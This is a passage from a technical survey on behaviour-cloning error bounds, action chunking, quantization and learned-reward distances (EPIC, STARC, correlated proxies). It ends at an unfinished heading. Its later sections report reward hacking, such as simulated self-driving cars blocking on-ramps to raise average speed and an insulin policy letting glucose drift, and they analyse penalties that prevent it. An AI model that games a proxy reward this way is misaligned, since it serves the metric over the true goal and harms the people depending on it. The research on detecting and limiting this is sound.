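The bounds for behaviour cloning in the last two sections depend on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. A robot's actions are real numbers, such as joint torques, and a learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider an expert whose action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. After $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can predict the action to within about $1/n$, yet it disagrees with the expert on a new input with probability 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the quadratic bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is uninformative. The bound for log-loss cloning is also uninformative, because the Hellinger distance is at its maximum if the learner never exactly matches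 a deterministic expert.

The error therefore has to be measured as a distance. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's in the states the expert visits. Whether a small $\varepsilon$ is harmless depends on how the system responds to slightly wrong actions.

### A gain below or above 1

Let $x_t$ be the displacement of a robot arm from its intended path at step $t$, and let $u_t$ be the correction it applies:

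$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t.$$

If the policy reacts in proportion to the displacement, with $u_t = b\,x_t$, then $x_{t+1} = (a+b)\,x_t$. Each step multiplies the displacement by the gain $a+b$. Over 100 steps, small errors have these effects:

| Gain | Displacement from one initial error of 0.001 | Displacement if every step adds an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00000003 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
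| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 1.1 | 14 | 138 |

Suppose that $a = 0.9$, so the arm drifts back to its path without any correction, and that the expert's arm starts on the path and stays there. Every demonstration then consists of zeros. A learner with $b = 0.2$ fits this data perfectly, but its gain is 1.1, so its reactions make a stable system unstable.

Control theorists use a general definition of stability that covers this example. Take any two starting states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and any two sequences of actions. The system is exponentially stable if, for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$,

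$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u_k'\|.$$

The effect of any difference in state or action then fades at a fixed rate. The system is open-loop stable if this holds for the dynamics alone. It is closed-loop stable if this holds when a policy reacts to the state at every step and $u_k$ is added to the policy's action. The arm with $a = 0.9$ is open-loop stable, but with the learner's $b = 0.2$ it is not closed-loop stable.

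If the learner's policy is closed-loop stable on the real system, errors do not compound. For rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the regret by

$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,H\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. With $C = L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $30H\varepsilon$. An average error is enough here, but only together with a uniform condition on the system and the policy, since stability has to hold for all pairs of states. A learner that knew the dynamics could search only among policies that satisfy the condition. A learner that has only demonstrations cannot check it.

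### The exponential lower bound

One might hope that a well-behaved expert in a well-behaved system would be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it is not. Their theorem concerns a family of problems in which the expert is deterministic, the expert and the dynamics are smooth, and the system is exponentially stable both with the expert and without it. The learner does not know the dynamics. Some algorithm reaches an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's distribution after $n$ demonstrations. But any algorithm that returns what they call a simple policy has, on at least one problem in the family, a regret of order at least

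$$1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policies are. With $H = 100$, the amplification is about 130. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, which is one of the rates the theorem allows, keeping the bound constant while adding another 100 steps takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

The proof rests on two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the action has two components, $u$ and $v$. For one choice of the constants in the construction, the systems and their experts are:

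| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + v$ | $0.2y + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are stable without any control, and each expert brings $x$ to zero in one step. Half of the demonstrations start with $x = 0$. In these, both experts apply $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, so $x$ stays at zero and the recordings are identical in the two systems. A smooth learner that copies this behaviour must apply approximately $u = bx - 0.6y$ near the origin, for some $b$ that the data do not determine. Its gain on $x$ is $1.4 + b$ in system 1 and $-0.9 + b$ in system 2. The best compromise is $b = -0.25$, which gives gains of 1.15 and −1.15, so an error in $x$ grows by 15% per step in either system. At that rate, an error of $10^{-6}$ grows to about 1 within 100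 steps.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In system 1 the displacement $x$ would grow on its own, but $x$ also pushes $y$ down, which pulls $x$ back. Copying the expert's $-0.6y$ removes this restoring effect, and the learner lacks the information to replace it. But a learner that does nothing has a large error on the demonstrations.

The first small error in $x$ comes from the other half of the demonstrations, which start in a different region. There, the expert's first action is a complicated function of the state and brings the system exactly to the origin. The learner can only approximate this function, so its first action leaves the system about $\varepsilon_n$ away from the origin.

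Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system built this way. As training went on, the cloned policy's loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when run on the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable by itself.

### Which learners escape

The lower bound covers every algorithm that uses only demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice and offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. It applies only when the algorithm returns a simple policy. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Dropping any one of these restrictions can make the construction behind the bound fail.

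For example, consider a one-dimensional system with displacement $x$ and action $u$, where the next displacement is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$ and the learner doesn't know which. If the policy is $u = bx$ with a fixed $b$, then in at least one of the two cases the displacement grows in size by a factor of at least 1.1 at every step. A policy that depends on time can instead alternate between $u = 1.1x$ and $u = -1.1x$. One of these actions cancels the displacement, and if the other comes first, it multiplies the displacement by 2.2. A policy with memory can work out the sign by comparing the displacement before and after its first action, then cancel any displacement that remains.

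A policy could also choose between the two corrections at random at each step. After 20 steps, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that any displacement remains, but if it does, it is about seven million times larger than at the start. For a broad class of smooth policies with this kind of randomness, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, in which compounding errors are large but rare. A deterministic policy can instead switch between the corrections across ever narrower bands around zero, which makes it extremely non-smooth.

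These ways around the lower bound all rely on open-loop stability or on the low dimension of the example. If the dynamics may be unstable without the expert, the lower bound rises to order $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant ceiling. It then holds for every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses. The theorem requires the state to have enough dimensions, at least 43 for 100 steps.

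### Action chunking

In action chunking, a robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking removes the exponential growth in error if the system is open-loop stable. Their theorem bounds the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories, summed over the episode, by the squared error on the expert's data times a constant that does not depend on $H$. Each chunk must come from a policy that would be stable under some model of the dynamics, but the model need not be accurate. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants.

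For the arm with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, suppose the learner's model wrongly predicts that the displacement halves at every step, so it plans corrections of $0.2x$, $0.1x$, $0.05x, \ldots$ If the arm replans at every step, it uses only the first correction from each plan. The displacement then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and predicting eight actions ahead brings no benefit. If the arm instead carries out eight planned corrections before replanning, the displacement at the end is about $0.64x$, because the corrections die away and the arm tends to return on its own. Over 96 steps, an error shrinks to about 0.5% of its initial size instead of growing 9,400-fold.

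Chunking has the opposite effect on an unstable system. With $a = 1.1$, any displacement that the plan does not correct more than doubles over eight steps without feedback. Zhang and colleagues found chunking disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is open-loop unstable. In Tool Hang, a simulated manipulation task, the learner predicts target positions, and a built-in controller that tracks them makes the system stable. Slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate in that task.

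Limiting compounding errors may not be why chunking is popular in robotics. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested another explanation. People who demonstrate a task pause, repeat movements and follow plans that the last one or two camera frames do not reveal. A policy that sees only those frames may repeat an alignment movement forever because it can't tell how often it has already done so. Long chunks commit the policy to one course of action.

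Zeng and colleagues trained policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best at an intermediate number. When the demonstrations came from automated experts that used only information available to the policy, carrying out one action at a time was best on all four tasks. On a furniture assembly task, adding hidden plans and pauses to the automated expert made it useful again to carry out more actions between observations.

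They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the same task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the automated expert without pauses did best when it executed four actions at a time, which fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best execution length only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which an expert corrects failures, also had little effect on it. The best length did not shift noticeably for policies trained on the expert with hidden plans.

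Longer histories made more difference. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the success rates over 20 trials were:

| Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions at a time | 8 actions at a time |
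|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

With so few trials, the difference between 90% and 75% could be due to chance, but the best execution length shifts in the same direction as in the simulations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also reports matching chunking's performance without explicit chunking, in simulation and on real robots. Compounding errors seem to explain part of chunking's benefit when data are scarce, while missing history explains more of it in larger datasets. However, the direct comparison of these two explanations comes from a single task.

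### Stabilising controllers

Engineers can stabilize an unstable system by adding a controller. In *Imitating Complex Trajectories* (Block, Pfrommer and Simchowitz, 2023), the learner predicts short sequences of simple controllers instead of raw actions. Each controller has the form $u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are a recorded state and action, and $K$ sets how strongly the robot reacts when it leaves the recorded path. For the unstable arm with $a = 1.1$, $K = -0.6$ reduces the gain to 0.5. The method also assumes that suitable values of $K$ are available during training. They can come from the robot's existing position controller or from a calculation that requires a differentiable simulator.

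Block and colleagues also require total variation continuity, which means that the policy's distributions over actions at two nearby states must almost coincide. They achieve this by adding noise to the states during training and, unusually, also when the robot acts. If the noise is normally distributed and two states are one hundredth of a standard deviation apart, the noisy inputs can be coupled so that they are identical 99.6% of the time. It then makes sense again to count exact matches, even though the actions are continuous. If both conditions hold and the learner's error on the demonstrator's states is small, the learner's distribution of states and actions stays close to the demonstrator's at every step.

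### Noise in the demonstrations

Noise can also make the demonstrations more informative. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system, the policies are smooth and the expert's states are spread out enough, with a density that varies gradually over a solid region. Together, spread-out data and smoothness turn a bound on the average error into a uniform bound. Suppose the states are uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1 and the learner's error changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. If the error is 0.01 at some point away from the ends, it must be similar nearby, which adds at least 0.0001 to the average. An average error below 0.0001 therefore rules out an error of 0.01 at any such point. The same argument gives a much weaker bound in high dimensions.

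Skilled experts seldom produce data like this, because they stay close to a good path. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to the actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the action that the expert intended. In the arm example, the noise pushes the arm off its path, and the recordings then show how the expert brings it back, which rules out $b = 0.2$. If half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the squared trajectory error is at most of order

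$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \times \text{the squared error on the mixed data}.$$

The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and a smooth expert that stabilises the system, but the system need not be stable without the expert. Smoothness also limits how large $\sigma$ may be. The $2^H$ result applies to learners that see only the expert's undisturbed behaviour, so the bound doesn't contradict it.

An intermediate step in the proof replaces uniform accuracy everywhere with uniform accuracy in a thin tube around the expert's path. To stay within a distance $r$ of the expert, the learner needs an error of at most a constant times $r$ throughout this tube. Apart from a small margin of order $r^2$, the tube extends only in directions in which wrong actions can push the system, and noise provides data exactly there. The learner also needs the clean half of the data, because noise shifts the path in a nonlinear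 system. In some problems, a learner trained only on noisy runs keeps a squared error of order at least $\sigma^4$, even if it fits them perfectly.

On HalfCheetah, this method performed as well as DAgger, although the data were collected in one batch before training. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one led to very poor performance when the noise was large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate noise may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots.

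In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) use ordinary recordings to train the policy to match both the expert's action and how that action changes from one step to the next. With 10,000 recorded steps, adding this to an offline reinforcement learning method raised the score from 2.7 to 82.3 on a simulated walking task, but only from 1.7 to 3.9 on HalfCheetah. Their bound on the distance from the expert's trajectory uses the largest error along the expert's path, and it still grows exponentially with time. The extra training signal also covers only changes along the direction of travel, so it adds nothing if the expert never leaves a fixed point, as in the arm example.

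### Action quantization

Quantization makes the actions discrete, so a robot can use the kind of model that predicts words. The designer divides the range of each action into bins and replaces every action with the centre of its bin. With 256 equal bins between −1 and 1, no action moves by more than $\varepsilon_q = 1/256 \approx 0.004$. This is a uniform error bound, but it applies to a fixed rounding rule, not a trained model, so the designer can compute and choose it in advance.

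A learner can match a bin exactly, so log-loss training gives a meaningful guarantee again. The rounding still disturbs the system at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove a regret bound of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q$$

for experts that randomise, provided that the dynamics are exponentially stable, the policies satisfy total variation continuity and the class contains the quantized expert. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. With $H = 100$ and 256 bins, the second is about 39 out of a possible regret of 100, and it takes about 10,000 bins to bring it down to 1.

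Cao and Xie can reduce the second term to $H\varepsilon_q$, or 0.4 with 256 bins, without requiring the policies to be continuous. The learner also fits a model of the dynamics, simulates an entire episode from the starting state, and carries out the simulated actions without observing the states it actually reaches, in effect as one long chunk. But this requires an accurate model of the whole episode. No method that learns each step's policy from the recordings up to that step can improve on order $H\varepsilon_q$ in general, even with unlimited data.

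Deterministic experts need a different condition, because a deterministic policy satisfies total variation continuity only if its action is locally constant. Cao and Xie use a relaxed version that ignores small differences between actions. For equal bins, this version holds in a useful form if the expert does not react too strongly to small displacements. In the arm example with $a = 0.9$, a constant difference of one unit in the action eventually shifts the arm by 10 units, so the expert's correction must change by less than 0.1 per unit of displacement, which is also the condition for the gain to stay below 1.

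Some robotics systems learn the quantizer from data instead, which usually gives a small average error on the expert's actions but no uniform bound. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a deterministic expert whose actions vary gradually with the state. The average quantization error is of order $\varepsilon_q$, but the quantized expert's regret is of order $H$, however small $\varepsilon_q$ is. This example has no estimation error, since the policy is the expert's own with its actions rounded. With normally distributed noise in the dynamics, the regret can still be of order $H/|\log\varepsilon_q|$. For $H = 100$ steps and $\varepsilon_q = 10^{-6}$, this ratio is about 7.

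## How close must a learned reward be to the true one before it can be optimised?

Unlike the imitation learners described so far, a policy that maximises a learned reward does not copy an expert's actions, and it may reach states or produce responses that are not in the recorded data. If the learned reward is also accurate on these, the policy's regret grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

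For a single response, a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ limits the regret to $2\varepsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the learned reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, so a policy's learned and true totals differ by at most $H\varepsilon$. The regret is at most the sum of these differences for the comparison policy and the learned policy, so it cannot exceed $2H\varepsilon$, which is 2 for $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The regret can reach this limit. Suppose one route has a true reward of 0.02 at every step and another has 0, while the learned reward is 0.01 on both. The routes tie under the learned reward, so the optimiser may choose the second and lose 2 over 100 steps.

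### Rescaling and shaping

Uniform accuracy is sufficient, but it is far from necessary. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the numbers a great deal and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. So does potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and a designer adds 100 points for every metre towards the door and subtracts 100 for every metre away from it. Without discounting, every route from the same starting point to the door collects the same total bonus, so the best route stays the best. The raw difference between the two rewards is nevertheless 100 per metre. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policies, and that any other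 added term changes them in some environment.

A small raw distance can also be misleading. A reward function that is close to zero everywhere is close to its negative, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders. The $2H\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but it may exceed the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores scale and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The evaluator first replaces each reward function $R$ by a standard version:

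$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, drawn independently from distributions the evaluator chooses. Any shaping term in $R$ cancels out of this expression. The evaluator then draws transitions from a coverage distribution $D$ and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

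In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. If the agent can choose any of the three states, it goes to A, and a test of its behaviour finds nothing wrong. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst option. With equal weight on the three states, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and an EPIC distance of 0.5, so comparing them directly reveals the problem.

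The regret bound requires $D$ to cover the transitions that the two rewards' optimal policies make, and it is tightest when $D$ resembles those policies' own distributions. Suppose that at no time step does either reward's optimal policy make a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is under $D$. Then optimising $R_B$ instead of the true reward $R_A$ costs at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

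where $\|R_A\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The proof repeats the $2H\varepsilon$ argument with an average error in place of the uniform one, at the price of the factor $K$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$. The numbers are demanding. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 10$ and a true reward of size 1, a guaranteed regret of at most 1 requires a distance of about 0.00006, which means a correlation of 0.99999999.

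In experiments, rewards at much larger distances from the true one could still produce good policies, provided the coverage distribution was broad enough. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models for a maze in which a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They also built a reward by hand, called Mirage, that matches the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's estimated EPIC distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, and the true return of a policy trained on it.

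| Reward | Random policy's data | Expert's data | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's data, and it looks better than either learned reward on the random policy's data. Its flaw shows up only on the mixture, because the expert's actions take the point around the wall and the random actions then lead it away from the goal. An evaluator who did not know about the spot would have had no particular reason to choose that mixture.

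EPIC has another weakness when the reward is a trained model. Because it draws $S$, $A$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates the model on transitions that cannot occur, such as a jump across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these transitions lie outside the model's training distribution, where its outputs are inaccurate. It proposes a distance, DARD, that draws next states from the environment's dynamics instead. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers a related problem: when the available data contain few of the possible transitions, the averages in the standard version of a reward are hard to estimate.

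### STARC

EPIC's bound limits the regret in relation to the size of the true reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that the right yardstick is the range of the true reward, meaning the expected total under the best policy minus that under the worst. A loss of 1 is small if the range is 1,000 and total if the range is 1. Their distances, called STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), take three steps:

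1. Replace each reward by a standard version that removes shaping and also removes differences that average out over the random next state. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, paying 2 in one and 0 in the other is the same as paying 1 in both. One way to do this is to fix any policy, compute its value function $V$, and use the average of $R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')$ over the next state $S'$.
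2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with an ordinary norm, such as the square root of the summed squares.

In the example with states A, B and C, these steps give a distance of 1, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC metric $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that

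$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

whenever $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. This covers any change of policy that the learned reward does not count as a loss, including changes made by an optimiser that stops early. In the example, a policy that picks A or B with equal probability has a learned reward of 0.5, the same as a policy that always picks C. Switching from one to the other lowers the true reward from 0.75 to 0, although the policy that is optimal for the learned reward has no regret at all.

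They also prove a matching lower bound. For some constant $L > 0$, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least $L$ times the range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC has neither property in this sense. Its bound covers any pair of policies, but $\|R_A\|_2$ can be far larger than the range, so the bound may allow a loss as large as the whole range. Two rewards can also rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because all policies do equally well when actions have no effect. The standard version of STARC avoids this problem because it depends on the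 dynamics of a particular environment.

The constant $U$ hides the difference between uniform and average error. Consider a one-step choice among a million responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0. The learned reward is correct except on one response, which it scores at 2 instead of 0. With Euclidean norms, the STARC distance is about 0.004. An optimiser picks that response and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1, a loss equal to the full range of the true reward, so $U$ must be at least 250 in this environment. The theorem gives a fixed $U$ for each environment, but $U$ may grow with the number of states and actions.

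Skalse and colleagues compared distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same norms, rising to 0.873 with a different norm. They also estimated the distance from samples in a simulated robot arm task with continuous states. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for its negative. The rewards in between came out in the expected order. Such an estimate can rank reward models without guaranteeing that any of them has small regret.

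### Unhackable rewards

A stricter requirement is that a change of policy that raises the learned reward never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. If the learned and true rewards are not hackable, the requirement holds for every change of policy within the set.

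In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. Suppose the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This simplified reward is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If one set of rooms earns more of the simplified reward than another, it contains at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The kitchen can at most cancel that advantage, so the set's true reward is never lower. Rewarding only the attic is not safe, because the robot would then choose to clean the attic alone over the other two rooms.

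Randomised policies make even the safer simplification hackable. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The simplified reward is 1 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second, but the true reward is 1 for the first and 1.9 for the second.

In general, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an episode. Mixing the best policy with the worst in varying proportions moves the expected reward smoothly from one extreme to the other. Any policy therefore matches some mixture under the true reward and some mixture under the learned one. If the proportions differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy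 under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. The proportions must therefore agree for every policy if the pair is unhackable, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still contain small continuous variations in every direction. But if the set is finite and its policies differ in behaviour, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, although the other reward may still describe the task poorly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)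 uses a set of two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward. Its guarantee rules out the case in which the new policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward but lower under the true one. The guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies that an optimiser passes through.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, but it does not follow that optimisation is unsafe, because the definition of hackability ignores the size of a reversal. A learned reward at a tiny STARC distance from the true one is hackable, but optimising it may lead to very little loss of true reward. The definition also counts policies with a low learned reward and a high true one, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues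 acknowledge both points, and give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the learned reward correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits, not that it be right about all policies. This average condition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

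One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy optimised for average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the problem can't be detected from the correlation under human driving.

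Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the reference policy, and let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there. Here $J$ and $\hat J$ stand for a policy's average true and proxy rewards per step, with later steps discounted. If the new policy $\pi$ visits only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

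where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over states and actions.

The proof again uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. It rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and it has variance $1-\rho^2$. Its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

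Suppose $\chi^2 = 1$ and the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.40 standard deviations, but if the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.13 and the true reward may have fallen. The policy in the one-in-a-million example has a $\chi^2$ of about 10,000, so even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by more than 44 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

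The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Huang and colleagues proposed a chi-squared penalty for preference data at about the same time. In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty must apply to the states a policy visits, not only to its choice of action in each state. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement, because slightly different actions can lead to very different states. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

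Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the RLHF setting, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better in every setting.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
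| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in all five settings. Penalising divergence in visited states helped a lot in glucose control, where the usual KL penalty on actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. The evidence that a chi-squared penalty works better than a KL penalty is weaker. In the RLHF setting, the gap between the two is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, and in the pandemic setting a KL penalty on visited states did best, at −10.24. The figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, and a developer who cannot observe the true reward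 would have to choose the strength in some other way. The divergence between visited states has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it, and the theorem does not cover errors in that estimate.

The guarantee is also limited because it compares the new policy only with the reference policy, so regret against the best policy can remain large unless the reference is already nearly optimal. For any correlation below 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound never rises above zero, so the penalty prevents hacking but does not guarantee any improvement. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but it does depend on shaping, so even harmless shaping can make a proxy fail the condition.

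### The cost of an average guarantee

A better algorithm cannot in general remove the coverage factor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers learning from a fixed dataset when the best reward function in the class has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the data. For every learner, some true reward consistent with this assumption forces a regret of order

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{N}}$$

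with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Here $C$ is the coverage coefficient, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal F|$ the number of reward functions in the class and $N$ the number of examples. More data reduce only the second term. Amortila and colleagues had proved that learners restricted to the class cannot avoid such amplification in regression, and this result also covers learners that may return something outside it.

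With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first term is of order 0.1. Optimising a learned reward with a uniform error of 0.01 would give a regret of at most 0.02 on the same one-step task, whatever the coverage.

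## How much data coverage do RLHF and direct preference optimisation need?

A bound on average error is useful only for policies that the data cover. Song and colleagues showed that, in preference learning, which policies the data must cover depends on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs coverage of every policy the learner might return. RLHF samples from the policy it is training and needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The theorem for RLHF also has a uniform condition that limits the size of the learned reward on every response.

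### The reward implied by a policy

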